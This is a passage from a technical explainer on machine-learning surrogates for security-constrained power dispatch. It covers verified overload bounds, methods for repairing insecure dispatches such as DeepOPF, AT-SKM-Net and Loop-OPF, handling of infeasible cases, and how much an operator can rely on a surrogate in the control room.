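Some verified bounds for dispatch problems give little or no information about a surrogate's overloads. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound on how much more a DC surrogate's dispatch can cost than the best one. The solver searches for the load and alternative dispatch that maximize this difference. The problem has soft line limits and does not include outages.

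A bound on cost indirectly limits overloads if they are priced high enough. Suppose someone proved that the triangle surrogate's dispatch never costs more than $1,000 an hour above the optimum, with post-outage overloads priced at MISO's $1,500/MW. Each megawatt over the cap at bus 1 adds a net $2,970, so the overload could be at most about a third of a megawatt on each line. On a larger grid, savings elsewhere can offset a penalty, so the limit on overloads would be much looser.

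*Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues, 2025) applies interval propagation directly to the SCOPF, without a surrogate. The inputs are the permitted ranges of generation and flexible demand, and the output is an upper bound on the market surplus (the value of the power to consumers minus its cost) that any dispatch could achieve. On a grid with 8,316 buses and 6,289 line outages, computing the bound took 23.8 seconds on average for one time interval. On grids small enough for an exact solver, the bound was on average less than 4% from the true optimum, though one case was off by 22.6%.

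The result helps judge how far a dispatch might be from the best possible surplus, and it shows that a GPU can compute intervals for about 75 million post-outage flows. But it does not show that intervals can prove those flows safe. An upper limit on the surplus requires only a lower limit on the overload penalties, which is zero for any flow whose interval includes an acceptable value. A security proof must instead use the largest flow in each interval, which may be far above the rating.

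### What outages add to the proof

Line outages don't change the neural network. In the DC model, each post-outage flow is a weighted sum of the generator outputs and loads, so the LODFs act as one more linear layer. But outages do increase the number of flows to bound. In the triangle, the three single-line outages leave six flows in total. Four equal g and the other two are zero, so the 149.5 MW bound covers all six. Park and Van Hentenryck's 6,515-bus grid has 58.5 million such flows. At one second per flow, proving a separate bound for each would take nearly two years on one machine.

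A developer would probably clear most of them in bulk with linear bounds, then use branch-and-bound on the rest. The verifier should carry the bounds all the way back to the loads. Bounding each generator separately and then combining the ranges would repeat the mistake that gave 154 MW in the triangle, with hundreds of generators instead of two.

Of the alternatives in Chevalier and colleagues' paper, chaining the ReLU identity over every flow in both directions would add about 117 million units to the network. The line-status formulation needs only about 27,000 binary variables for the same grid, three for each of its 9,037 lines (one for the line's status and two to pick out the tightest limit), but its looseness was already a problem with four lines.

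Generator outages are harder because the proof would have to include the binary variables for primary response and the search for the response signal n. The 6,515-bus grid needs 449,400 of these variables, whereas the neural networks of Venzke and colleagues have 150 units. Encoding the search is possible in principle, since Chen and colleagues have encoded a similar binary-search layer for a mixed-integer solver. However, their layer runs once per dispatch, and this search would run once per lost generator.

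With AC flows, each outage produces its own set of voltages, and finding them requires a power flow solver. The need for a solver also prevented bounds on the generator-predicting network, and here it arises for every outage.

A proof applies to one grid layout and one set of network weights, so each maintenance configuration needs its own proof, and retraining the network invalidates them all. Hourly line ratings are easier to handle if the surrogate doesn't take them as inputs, because the developer can then prove a bound on the flow instead of the overload, and the operator can compare that bound with the current rating. In the triangle example, the bound of 149.5 MW would mean an overload of at most 9.5 MW on a hot day when the line's rating is 140 MW. If the surrogate does take ratings as inputs, the proof must cover every permitted combination of loads and ratings.

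### When the verifier or the grid model is wrong

Some verifiers make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect results from the program that finished fourth in the competition's main track and one from the winner, including answers that lacked a required counterexample. They also include a description of another entrant, SobolBox, whose safety proofs rely on sampling and are "high-confidence but unsound". A buyer should therefore ask which program produced a bound and how.

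Running a second verifier is a sensible precaution and need not take much effort. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and it settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Ordinary tests also help, because a single sampled overload above the proved bound shows that there is a mistake somewhere.

Rounding is a smaller concern. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs with limited precision, so rounding could push a result right at a limit to either side of it. A margin such as the triangle's 0.5 MW is far larger than ordinary rounding errors in a network that size.

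An error in the grid model is more serious, because even a correct proof may then fail to bound the real overload. For example, the real triangle might also have a small low-voltage line from bus 1 to bus 3, with a reactance of 8 and a limit of 25 MW, that the model leaves out. At the proved maximum of 149.5 MW from bus 1, this small line carries 11.5 MW while the grid is intact. If line 1-3 fails, the small line carries a fifth of the output, or 29.9 MW, which is 4.9 MW over its limit. The proof covers every load from 260 to 320 MW and every line in the model, but it misses this overload because the small line, like the 92 kV network in 2011, was not in the model.

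The DC approximation is also a model error, but its rough size is known. To cover it, the proof would have to show that g stays below about 136 MW, the same threshold as in the DC check. Developers can treat other uncertain quantities similarly, by giving a reactance or a rating a range instead of a single value and proving the bound over the whole range. This loosens the bound and slows the proof, and it covers only errors that someone has thought to include.

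## Correcting a dispatch before it is issued

When the check finds an overload, the operator needs a different dispatch, usually within the same five-minute interval. A repair changes the surrogate's dispatch until it meets the limits. The most dependable repairs enforce every post-outage limit at once, which is nearly as hard as solving the original problem. Several faster methods enforce only some of the limits or have published results only for easier problems.

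In the triangle, the surrogate's 156 MW at bus 1 is 6 MW too high. Moving 6 MW from bus 1 to bus 3 corrects this and raises the cost by $180 an hour. In this example, the corrected dispatch is also the cheapest secure one.

On a larger grid, the operator has to work out which generators to move. Suppose line k exceeds its limit after the loss of line l. Moving 1 MW from generator a to generator b lowers that post-outage flow by

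s = PTDF(k,a) − PTDF(k,b) + LODF(k,l) × [PTDF(l,a) − PTDF(l,b)]

For line 1-2 after the loss of line 1-3, this is 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 1, so removing a 6 MW overload takes a 6 MW move. That move also changes the flow on every other line after every other outage, and may push another line over its limit. Fixing overloads one at a time can therefore keep bringing back the same overloads, so a reliable repair has to consider all the limits together.

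### The nearest secure dispatch

The usual way to do this is to look for the secure dispatch closest to the predicted one. With pᵢ for the surrogate's output for generator i, the problem reads:

- minimise Σ |gᵢ − pᵢ|
- subject to power balance, the generator limits, the base-case line limits and every post-outage line limit

These are the constraints of the SCOPF. Only the objective differs, because the repair minimises the distance from the prediction instead of the cost. For the 6,515-bus grid of Park and Van Hentenryck, the repair would have to keep the same 64 million post-outage flows within limits, with the same 449,400 binary variables for primary response.

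If a solver has to handle all the constraints anyway, it could minimise the cost directly, without the surrogate. The repair is worth doing only if it is faster than this, which can happen in two main ways. The distance may be easier to minimise than the cost, or the prediction may be so close to secure that the solver needs to consider only a few of the limits.

The nearest secure dispatch is also not always the cheapest. Suppose bus 3 had a second generator that costs $80/MWh. The repair could then raise either generator at bus 3 by 6 MW. Both results would be equally close to the prediction, but one would add $180 an hour and the other $360. Adding a small cost term to the objective would break such ties. A repair also doesn't lower the cost of a prediction that is already secure. If the surrogate returns 144 MW for bus 1, the nearest secure dispatch is the prediction itself, which costs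 $180 an hour more than necessary.

### DeepOPF's projection

The 2019 DeepOPF surrogate already had a repair of this kind. After each prediction, Pan and colleagues check the generator limits and the line limits after every listed line outage. If the dispatch fails, a solver finds the nearest one that passes. They measure distance by the sum of absolute changes, as above, which makes the repair a linear program.

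They tested a 300-bus grid with 318 line outages. The surrogate's own dispatch was secure in 81.7% of cases, and the others broke only one or two line limits. These were the average times:

| Calculation | Time |
|---|---|
| Prediction and check, no repair needed | 15 ms |
| Prediction, check and repair | 378 ms |
| Exact solver | 5,766 ms |

Repairing one or two broken limits made the calculation 25 times slower, because the linear program contains all the other limits too. It was still 15 times faster than the exact solve. Part of that advantage probably comes from the quadratic costs in this experiment, which gave the exact solver a harder objective to minimise. With constant prices per MWh, as in the triangle, the SCOPF for line outages is also a linear program, and much of the advantage could disappear.

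The 300-bus test was also easy, because loads stayed within 10% of their usual values and line limits seldom mattered. On a 118-bus grid, Pan and colleagues then adjusted the limits until about 20% of them were binding. Repair raised the share of the surrogate's dispatches that were secure from 0% to 100%. The cost was within 0.2% of the optimum, but the speedup over the exact solver fell from 338 times to 16.

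In the same test they replaced the neural network with a crude method that averaged the dispatches of the 50 most similar training cases. After repair, these dispatches were also all secure, and they cost less than 0.3% above the optimum. On a congested grid, then, the security came entirely from the repair. The neural network made the result slightly cheaper, and produced it faster because it didn't have to search 50,000 stored cases.

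### Repairing in rounds

Velloso and Van Hentenryck took on the harder problem with primary response, where the binary variables make a single large repair impractical. Their repair reuses the exact algorithm, which starts with few limits and adds the violated ones. It changes only the master problem, which now looks for the dispatch nearest to the prediction instead of the cheapest:

1. Find the dispatch nearest to the prediction that meets the limits included so far.
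2. Work out the primary response to each generator loss, and check every line.
3. If the worst overload is at most 0.05 MW, stop.
4. Otherwise add the violated line limits, and the response variables for the generator loss that caused the worst overload, then return to step 1.

Correction takes very few rounds when the prediction is almost secure. In the triangle, the first round returns 156 MW, the check finds the two overloads, and the second round returns 150 MW.

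Velloso and Van Hentenryck started the repair from the predictions of two surrogates, one trained only to imitate the solver and the other also trained with penalties on overloads, for a few generator losses that often caused them. They ran 200 test cases per grid on a laptop. The table gives the median time in seconds, with the longest in brackets.

| Buses | Exact algorithm | Repair after imitation | Repair after training with penalties |
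|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 0.21 (3.7) | 0.02 (1.6) | 0.03 (1.4) |
| 1,354 | 321.7 (741.8) | 5.3 (133.4) | 1.5 (8.4) |
| 1,888 | 5.5 (30.9) | 5.3 (18.1) | 2.1 (4.5) |

On the 1,354-bus grid, the penalties cut the longest repair from over two minutes to 8.4 seconds, which matters more to an operator with a deadline than the median does. Repair was faster even though the surrogate trained with penalties matched the solver's outputs slightly less well than the imitating surrogate. Its dispatches also differed more from the repaired ones, by 0.09% of total generation compared with 0.05%. But it was better at avoiding overloads. In the median case, its worst line was 0.005% over its limit, compared with 0.26% for the imitating surrogate. A buyer who plans to use this kind of repair should therefore choose the surrogate that breaks fewer limits, even if its average error is larger.

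The repaired dispatches cost 0.03% to 0.07% more than the exact ones on average. But on the 1,888-bus grid, the exact algorithm took a median of 5.5 seconds, so the repair saved only about three seconds.

These results cover only generator outages. In *Combining Deep Learning and Optimization for Preventive Security-Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow*, the journal version of the work, Velloso and Van Hentenryck (2021) list line outages as an extension and expect no major technical obstacle. That seems right, since Park and Van Hentenryck later ran the exact algorithm with both kinds of outage. But nobody seems to have published repair times for both kinds on the largest grids, where the exact algorithm takes hours and a fast repair would be most useful.

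### Why balancing power does not protect the lines

Many surrogates include a correction that takes less computation and makes generation equal load. In the DC model this is a single equation, and raising or lowering all the generators together will satisfy it. As the triangle example showed for the power-balance layer in PDL-SCOPF, this can turn a secure dispatch into an insecure one, because the layer uses the total shortfall but no information about where the lines are.

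Chehade and Zhu compare their Loop-OPF with eight earlier methods. Five meet the power balance exactly, but only two can also enforce line limits. These are DeepOPF, with its projection, and homeomorphic projection, which depends on a second learned mapping being valid.

In DC3, which Donti, Rolnick and Kolter published in 2021, a neural network predicts some of the variables, and the program solves the power balance equations for the rest. Unlike a balance layer, DC3 then takes a few gradient steps to shrink any remaining violations, keeping power balanced at each step.

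The gradient steps take line limits into account, but they are not guaranteed to remove every overload. Suppose each step in the triangle removes a tenth of the remaining overload. Ten steps would cut it from 6 MW to 2.1 MW, and getting below the specification's tolerance of 0.1 MW would take 39. Larger steps would be quicker here, but on a grid with many limits they can overshoot and create a new overload elsewhere. The steps also reduce a total over all the limits, so one violation can grow while the total falls.

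*AT-SKM-Net* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested DC3 on grids of 57, 118 and 300 buses. DC3 balanced power exactly on all three, but some dispatches on each grid still broke a line or generator limit. In Chehade and Zhu's tests on 300 buses without outages, DC3's worst line overload averaged only 0.3% of the line's rating, but its dispatches cost about three times the optimum and broke generator limits by large amounts. On 9,241 buses, the worst overload averaged 27 times the rating. This suggests that the training failed, possibly because Chehade and Zhu kept the settings meant for the 300-bus grid. The result is poor evidence of what DC3 could do with more careful training, but it shows that the correction steps cannot make up for a bad prediction.

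### AT-SKM-Net: fixing the worst limit, again and again

AT-SKM-Net, from September 2026, replaces the gradient steps with a procedure that does converge to a feasible dispatch, if one exists. The "SKM" stands for sampling Kaczmarz-Motzkin, a method for solving large sets of linear inequalities:

1. A neural network predicts a dispatch and the voltage angles, and gives each limit a score for how likely it is to be binding.
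2. The program moves the prediction to the nearest point where power balances at every bus.
3. It draws a sample of the limits. In the experiments, 80% of the sample followed the network's scores and 20% was uniformly random.
4. It finds the most violated limit in the sample and moves the solution just far enough to meet it, in a direction that keeps power balanced.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4.

For a limit of the form a·x ≤ b, the move in step 4 is

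x ← x − a (a·x − b) / ‖a‖²

where a has first had any part that would upset the power balance taken out. Suppose the neural network returns 156 MW for bus 1 and 140 MW for bus 3 of the triangle. Generation is 4 MW short, so step 2 adds 2 MW to each, giving 158 and 142 MW. Step 4 then moves 8 MW from bus 1 to bus 3, which gives 150 MW each. With one binding limit, a single move is enough. With several, meeting one limit can break another, and the program has to keep going.

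Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected distance to the feasible region shrinks by at least a fixed factor per repetition, as long as some of the sample is uniformly random. Because of the random part, this guarantee holds even when the prediction is bad, though the correction can take more repetitions. When they dropped half of the binding limits from the list that guided the sampling, the average number of repetitions on the 300-bus grid rose from 3.7 to 19.

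In the tests, AT-SKM-Net left no violation above a tolerance of 0.00001, including on outages that it had not seen in training:

| Buses | AT-SKM-Net (ms) | Conventional solver (ms) | Cost above optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 5.0 | 14.8 | 0.01% |
| 118 | 8.1 | 31.6 | 0.03% |
| 300 | 10.6 | 64.4 | 0.11% |

The 300-bus correction needed at most nine repetitions. Most of the saving over an earlier version of the method came from step 2. Removing a line changes the power-balance equations only slightly, so AT-SKM-Net updates their old factorisation instead of computing a new one. In single-precision arithmetic, the original form of this update failed on 303 of the 322 line outages for the 300-bus grid. A rescaled form failed on one outage in single precision and none in double precision.

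The size of the test problem Zhang and colleagues solved suggests that it covers a single grid layout, although they call it "N-1 security-constrained" and write out a preventive problem in their appendix, with one dispatch shared by every outage. On the 300-bus grid, the problem they solved has 369 variables, one angle for each of 300 buses and one output for each of 69 generators. It has 960 inequality limits, an upper and a lower limit for each of 411 lines and 69 generators. A preventive problem written the same way needs a separate set of angles for each outage, so with 322 outages it would have about 97,000 variables and 265,000 limits. The counts for the 57- and 118-bus grids also fit a single layout.

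AT-SKM-Net therefore appears to compute a new dispatch for a grid that has already lost a line. As with CANOS, a perfect score on that test does not show whether the dispatch in force would survive the next failure. The speedup also matters less here, because a conventional solver takes only 64 milliseconds and an operator has five minutes.

The method is not restricted to one layout. The preventive DC problem with line outages is also a set of linear inequalities, so the same steps and proof would apply. But the number of repetitions and the time each takes could be very different with 265,000 limits, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

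### Loop-OPF: letting the correction run to the end

Loop-OPF (November 2026), the network described earlier whose layers are the steps of an optimisation algorithm, has no separate repair step because it makes its prediction by repeatedly correcting the dispatch until it stops changing.

The triangle shows how the algorithm behaves before it stops. Suppose the 150 MW cap on bus 1 has one multiplier, which starts at its correct value of 30, the saving in dollars per megawatt. Output at bus 1 starts at 156 MW, and both step sizes are 0.5. With the standard version of the algorithm, the output reaches 150 MW on the third repetition, falls further to 147.5 MW, and is back up to 151.1 MW on the eleventh. The swings then shrink until the output settles at 150 MW. Stopping at the eleventh repetition would therefore give an insecure dispatch, although the dispatch at the ninth was secure.

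Chehade and Zhu's guarantee requires that the repetitions converge and that some dispatch meets every line limit with at least a little room to spare. Their proof does not establish convergence. To encourage it, they keep the step sizes within a range known to be sufficient for the standard algorithm, but the update they print leaves out that algorithm's extrapolation from the last two dispatches. Without the extrapolation, and with constant prices per MWh, the triangle's output would swing around 150 MW forever. Quadratic costs would damp the swings, and the code may include the extrapolation, but a buyer should ask whether it does.

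In the preventive test with 300 buses and 32 line outages, Chehade and Zhu also repaired the two baselines' dispatches by finding the nearest secure one. These are the results for 2,000 test cases, after training on 7,000:

| Surrogate | Secure before repair | Secure after repair | Cost above optimum after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from DeepOPF | 1.4% | 100% | at least 0.39% |
| Adapted from Giraud and colleagues | 15.7% | 100% | at least 0.39% |
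| Loop-OPF | 100% | not needed | less than 0.000001% |

Starting from a poor prediction and accepting the nearest secure dispatch instead of the cheapest adds 0.39% to the operating cost, or $3,900 an hour on a grid that costs $1 million an hour to run. But the repair made the dispatches from two very unreliable surrogates secure in every test case, which is probably the more useful result for someone who already has such a surrogate.

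The baselines may have been weaker than necessary. In the comparison without outages, Chehade and Zhu's version of DeepOPF had hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. Pan and colleagues used layers of that size for 30-bus and 57-bus systems, but used layers of 256, 128 and 64 units for a 300-bus system. If the preventive test also used the small version, a larger one might have produced secure dispatches more often.

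In a second experiment, Chehade and Zhu trained the networks for each grid on 22 line outages and 22 generator outages, then tested them on seven of each kind that were not used in training. They compared Loop-OPF with a dense network and a graph network that both received the new layout as an input. The figures are the worst line overload in each test case, as a percentage of the line's rating, averaged over all cases.

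| Buses | Dense network | Graph network | Loop-OPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9.9% | 6.2% | below 0.001% |
| 1,354 | 2.8% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| 2,869 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0% |
| 9,241 | 2.5% | 17.6% | 0.35% |

Both competing methods overloaded lines even though each had a layer that balanced power. The 2,869-bus grid is a weak test because its lines are rarely near their limits. As in the AT-SKM-Net experiments, every case required a new dispatch after the outage, so these results do not measure preventive security. The test cases with a lost generator also did not model primary response.

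Loop-OPF's 1.6% on the 1,354-bus grid shows how stopping early can affect the result. In the comparison without outages, the worst overload on that grid averaged 4.09 MW after 2,400 repetitions and 0.004 MW after 10,000. With 8,192 repetitions on the cases with and without outages, the average was below 0.21 MW on all four grids. On at least one grid, the average still exceeded the specification's tolerance of 0.1 MW, so even a long run needs a check at the end.

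On a data-centre GPU, 8,192 repetitions at 1.55 to 1.95 milliseconds each take 13 to 16 seconds on the three smaller grids. This fits easily into a five-minute interval but is hard to call fast. Even without outages, the correction took 3 to 4 seconds on the 300-bus grid, far longer than the 64 milliseconds that Zhang and colleagues' conventional solver took for a problem of that size on an Apple M4 chip.

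The algorithm suits GPUs and very large problems, so it might compare better on preventive dispatch for a big grid. Chehade and Zhu give no run time for their preventive test. With 32 outages, each repetition has 33 times as many line limits to process. Pan and colleagues' exact solver took under 6 seconds on a 300-bus grid with ten times as many outages, so it isn't clear that Loop-OPF saved any time.

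### Repairing a dispatch for AC limits

All the repairs so far work on DC flows, and a dispatch that they pass can still fail an AC check.

Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026), in *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*, start from the DC solution and train a neural network to predict the correction to each generator's output, along with the voltage settings. A nonlinear solver then adjusts the result until it satisfies the full AC equations and limits. It minimises

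w₁ × (changes in output)² + w₂ × (changes in voltage)² + w₃ × cost

summed over the generators. In the tests w₃ was 10,000 and w₁ was 0.1, so the solver was mostly minimising cost, with the prediction as a guide.

On a 9,241-bus grid, the repaired dispatches had no violations and cost 0.07% more than those from solving the AC problem directly. Chen and colleagues also tried a faster version that replaces the nonlinear solver with an ordinary power flow. It was 40 times faster than a conventional solver and kept every line within its limit, but some generators exceeded their reactive power limits. The largest violation averaged 0.66 per unit, which is 66 megavolt-amperes on the paper's scale. An operator should not ignore a violation of that size, because a generator that can't supply its share of reactive power can't maintain the voltage.

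The method handles an outage by recomputing the DC solution without the lost line and then applying the same correction, so it again produces a new dispatch for each layout. The tests also left out 11% to 13% of the sampled outages on the 9,241-bus grid because the DC problem had no solution or the AC equations were numerically difficult, although those are the outages an operator would most want to know about.

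For a preventive dispatch, a more practical approach is to alternate between a DC repair and an AC check. If a line's apparent power is too high after some outage, the operator lowers that line's DC limit for that outage and repairs again. In the earlier example where line 1-2 also carries 50 megavolt-amperes of reactive power after the loss of line 1-3, the DC limit should be

√(150² − 50²) ≈ 141 MW

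and the second repair moves about 9 MW more to bus 3, for roughly $260 an hour. If the voltage is also 5% low after the outage, the limit falls to √(142.5² − 50²), or about 133 MW, and the total extra cost is about $500 an hour. Each repair changes the voltages and the reactive power slightly, so the operator has to run the AC check again. There is no proof that the alternation will end, but the corrections normally get smaller each time.

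Shifting real power is also a poor way to fix some AC problems. If the voltage is too low at a bus far from any generator, changing voltage settings or switching in equipment that supplies reactive power may work much better.

### When no dispatch is secure

No repair can succeed if no secure dispatch exists. In the triangle, this happens when maintenance limits the generator at bus 3 to 130 MW, because bus 1 must then supply 170 MW.

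If a DC repair problem has no solution, a conventional solver can prove this and report it. AT-SKM-Net's procedure would instead alternate between two infeasible dispatches. Moving bus 1 down to 150 MW puts bus 3 at 150 MW, 20 MW over its maximum, and correcting bus 3 puts bus 1 back at 170 MW. In Loop-OPF, the multipliers would keep growing and the repetitions would never converge. An operator could mistake either failure for a case that needs more time. The published tests don't show how to tell the difference, because Zhang and colleagues kept only outages for which their solver found a solution, and Chehade and Zhu's guarantee assumes that a solution exists.

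AC repair is also difficult because the AC problem is not convex, so a nonlinear solver may fail even when a secure dispatch exists. A failure is therefore a reason to try another starting point, since it does not prove that no secure dispatch exists.

For DC flows, one extra variable makes the repair problem solvable in every case where the generators can meet the load:

- minimise t
- subject to |flow on line k after losing l| ≤ Rₖ + t for every k and l, with t ≥ 0
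- and the other constraints as before

If the smallest t is zero, the solver has found a secure dispatch. Otherwise, the smallest t is the lowest worst-case overload that any dispatch can achieve, which is 20 MW in the triangle. Item 6 of the specification requires the surrogate's worst overload to be no larger than that of an exact solution, so this t is the value to compare it with. Minimising the total overload, as the usual penalty does, may leave a large overload on one line to avoid small overloads on several others. An operator who worries more about small lines could multiply t by each line's rating, so that t measures overload relative to the rating.

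The triangle is 20 MW short of being secure, so the operator could find a customer at bus 3 who will agree to drop 20 MW of load, or bring the generator back from maintenance early. If lines 1-2 and 2-3 had the 15-minute emergency rating of 180 MW from the earlier example, they could carry the 170 MW flow at first. But the generator at bus 3 is already at its maximum, so the operator would have to disconnect 20 MW of load within those 15 minutes, and should arrange that before the failure.

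Switching lines can help too, but it changes which outages are dangerous. Opening line 1-2 would stop power from flowing through bus 2, which would remove the 20 MW overload and leave no line overloaded after an outage. But line 1-3 would then be bus 1's only connection, and losing it would leave bus 3 short by 170 MW, blacking out more than half the load.

### When time runs out

A repair may also be unfinished when the operator has to issue a dispatch. Neither the round-by-round repair nor the exact algorithm produces a secure dispatch until its last round, because every earlier dispatch breaks some limit. Loop-OPF can return a dispatch after any number of repetitions, which Chehade and Zhu present as an advantage, but that dispatch may be insecure.

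Velloso and Van Hentenryck suggest running the repair and the exact algorithm in parallel. In one example on the 1,354-bus grid, the repair produced a secure dispatch in 1.87 seconds. The exact algorithm's intermediate dispatches were insecure, but each gave a lower bound on the cost of any secure dispatch. The operator can compare the repaired dispatch's cost with this bound and stop waiting for the exact algorithm once the gap is too small to matter.

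Another option is to mix the prediction with a dispatch already known to be secure. Zhang and colleagues mention surrogates built on this idea, and note that it gives up some savings. With DC flows and line outages only, every flow changes in a straight line between the two dispatches. Let fₛ be a post-outage flow under the secure dispatch and fₚ the same flow under the prediction. If fₚ is over the limit R, the largest safe share of the prediction is

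(R − fₛ) / (fₚ − fₛ)

and the smallest of these shares over all the overloaded flows is safe for every line. Suppose the secure dispatch for the triangle has 120 MW at bus 1. The share is (150 − 120) / (156 − 120), or 5/6, and the mixture has 150 MW at bus 1. The calculation takes about as long as a check. On a larger grid the mixture will usually cost more than a proper repair, because one badly placed overload pulls every generator back towards the secure dispatch. With generator losses, the flows no longer change in a straight line, so the mixture needs another check.

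The secure dispatch has to serve the current load, so software can't simply reuse the one from the last interval. Suppose that dispatch took 150 MW from each generator, and the load has since risen from 300 to 310 MW. A power-balance layer like the one in PDL-SCOPF would add 5 MW to each generator, but 155 MW at bus 1 would be insecure. Only bus 3 can safely supply the extra 10 MW. Software that keeps a secure dispatch in reserve should therefore update and check it in every interval, before anyone needs it.

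## Deciding what the surrogate may do in the control room

An operator can give the same surrogate roles with very different amounts of responsibility, and each role needs its own evidence. A wrong prediction mostly wastes time or money if an exact solver or a full check runs before the dispatch is sent to the generators, but without either it can leave a line overloaded after the next outage. The roles below are ordered from least to most reliance on the neural network.

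### Studying many scenarios

A surrogate's speed is most useful when an operator wants to see tomorrow's dispatch under many combinations of load, wind and fuel prices. On Park and Van Hentenryck's 6,515-bus grid, the exact algorithm averaged 2 hours and 39 minutes per dispatch, so solving 10,000 combinations would take one machine about three years. The surrogate would solve them all in under two minutes, and a DC check of every dispatch would add as much as three hours.

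A wrong prediction here can't directly overload a line, but it can mislead the study's readers. If the predictions make cold evenings look easier to secure than they are, the operator may leave a slow-starting power station off and find the next evening that no secure dispatch exists. Tests on sampled conditions are enough for this role if the samples resemble the study's scenarios. The operator should also solve a few scenarios exactly, starting with those that a decision depends on.

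### Helping an exact solver

A neural network can predict which limits will bind, so that the solver can leave out the rest. The effect of a wrong prediction depends on whether the result is checked against all the limits. Suppose the neural network for the triangle leaves out the limits that apply after the loss of line 1-3, so that the solver returns 220 MW for bus 1. A full check would find the overloads, and the solver would add the missing limits and return 150 MW on the second attempt. Without the check, the operator would issue a badly insecure dispatch that came from an exact solver and looked optimal.

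Darleguy and Lesage-Landry's predictor identified the right set of constraints in 94.28% of cases on the 39-bus grid. In the remaining cases, their correction step makes the final answer match the solution to the full problem.

Similar methods exist for unit commitment, which decides which generators to switch on and when, usually a day ahead. Dispatch then sets the outputs of those that are running. The agenda in FERC's *Supplemental Notice of Technical Conference on Increasing Market and Planning Efficiency* (2026) includes work by GE Vernova, which makes grid software, on predicting which constraints will not bind. The abstract reports only the maximum reduction in solution time, 87%. A buyer would also want to know the average reduction and how often the method dropped a limit that mattered.

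A prediction can also give the solver a starting point. If the solver is free to move away from it, a bad start only makes the solve slower. A good start can make it much faster. Sharadga, Chehade and Mohammadi (2026), in *Evaluating a GPU-Enabled Solver for Scalable Unit Commitment in Large Power Grids*, found that a more accurate intermediate solution made the solver's next stage almost three times as fast in one comparison, although that solution came from an optimisation algorithm, not a neural network.

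Some methods go further and fix the yes-or-no decisions that the network is most confident about. The solver then searches only the remaining decisions, so a wrong fixed decision can make the result more expensive or leave the solver with no solution. If that happens, the software should release the fixed decisions and solve again.

The main evidence for all of these uses is timing tests that include the most difficult cases, because the solver and the check provide the security.

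### Proposing a dispatch for checking and repair

In this role the surrogate supplies the dispatch itself. A full check then tests that dispatch against every listed outage, and a repair step corrects any overload. The surrogate's errors affect the cost of the final dispatch and the time needed to reach it. They can still cause an overload if the check contains the same errors.

The operator needs to know how often dispatches fail the check in heavily loaded hours, how long the slowest repairs take, and whether the fallback works. A failure rate of 1% means about three repairs a day. A year-long trial can supply this evidence without risk to the grid if the surrogate runs alongside the existing dispatch software and the operator records the surrogate's dispatches without issuing them. A shorter trial would miss some seasons.

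Retraining changes the surrogate, so the tests need repeating each time. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that speakers at a 2026 industry panel, discussing AI in control rooms generally, warned against updating a model blindly in real time.

### Issuing a dispatch unchecked

If the operator issues the surrogate's predictions unchanged, one bad prediction can leave the grid insecure for at least five minutes. Conditions are usually similar in the next interval, so the same error may recur for hours. A clean test isn't enough to justify this, because even 5,000 tests without a failure are consistent with about 63 insecure dispatches a year.

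A verified bound showing no overload would justify this role. It would have to cover AC flows, every listed line and generator outage, the current layout and all permitted ratings. The published proof of line limits after outages covers a four-bus grid, uses DC flows and leaves out generator outages.

Leaving out the DC and AC checks also saves only a small fraction of a five-minute interval, so an operator has no good reason to do it. A DC check takes under a second on a grid with thousands of buses, and an AC check takes a few seconds on a large computer.

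### A time budget for one interval

The budget below is for the 6,515-bus grid, with line and generator outages. The AC figure is scaled up from the 80-core time for a 2,869-bus grid, assuming each power flow takes ten times as long. The times for reading data and issuing the dispatch are also assumptions, which each operator would have to replace.

| Seconds | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | Read loads, ratings and equipment status, and confirm that they are within the tested range | Assumed |
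| 30–31 | Predict the dispatch | 0.8 s on an ordinary processor, 11 ms on a GPU |
| 31–45 | Check every outage with DC flows, then AC flows | Under 1 s for DC, about 9 s for AC |
| 45–165 | Repair any DC overload | At most 8.4 s or 133 s on 1,354 buses, depending on the surrogate's training |
| 165–175 | Check the repaired dispatch with AC flows | About 9 s |
| 175–240 | Tighten the DC limits of lines that failed the AC check, then repair and check again | Assumed |
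| 240–300 | Choose a dispatch, let the operator review it, and send it to the generators | Assumed |

If the first dispatch passes, it is ready after 45 seconds. The repair time is the least certain entry in this budget. Velloso and Van Hentenryck report repair times only for generator outages on a much smaller grid, and their slowest repair after plain imitation would exceed the two minutes allowed here. An operator would have to measure repair times on its own grid before relying on this budget.

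Those measurements should include days when the grid is under stress. RTO Insider's *MISO Details Pricing Issues, Slow Market Solves During Winter Max Gen Emergency* (2026) reports that MISO's day-ahead models took longer to solve during a winter emergency because of their complexity. A surrogate would take the same few milliseconds in any conditions, but its predictions are likely to be worse in unusual ones, and worse predictions take longer to repair.

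### What to issue when the repair is late

The fallback has to be ready before the deadline, so the software should start preparing it at second 30, in parallel with the prediction. Three sources can supply one:

1. **The last secure dispatch.** The software adjusts it to the current load and checks it against the current ratings and outages.
2. **An exact solver.** This can be the dispatch program that the operator already uses, which solves a simpler problem. Its result goes through the same check.
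3. **The operator.** A person decides what to do if nothing passes.

At second 240, the software issues the cheapest dispatch that has passed every check and that the generators can reach in time from their present outputs. If the full security-constrained solve finishes early, the software applies the same criteria to its result.

Suppose the triangle's repair is late, and the only dispatch that has passed takes 140 MW from bus 1 and 160 MW from bus 3. It costs $10,800 an hour, $300 more than the cheapest secure dispatch, which comes to $25 over a five-minute interval. Falling back occasionally is cheap, so the deadline should be strict.

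The last secure dispatch is least dependable just after a line trips, because it was secure for a grid that still included that line. The software must then check the dispatch against possible further outages on the remaining grid. If the dispatch fails and the solver has no better one, the operator needs to see the worst overload, the outage that would cause it and how long the equipment could tolerate it. The remedy may be switching lines or reducing load, which a dispatch surrogate cannot do.

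The existing dispatch program should therefore stay in service as a fallback, with staff who know how to use it. An operator could switch the surrogate off for one day a month to confirm that the program still works and that the staff can still run it.

### How fast exact solvers are improving

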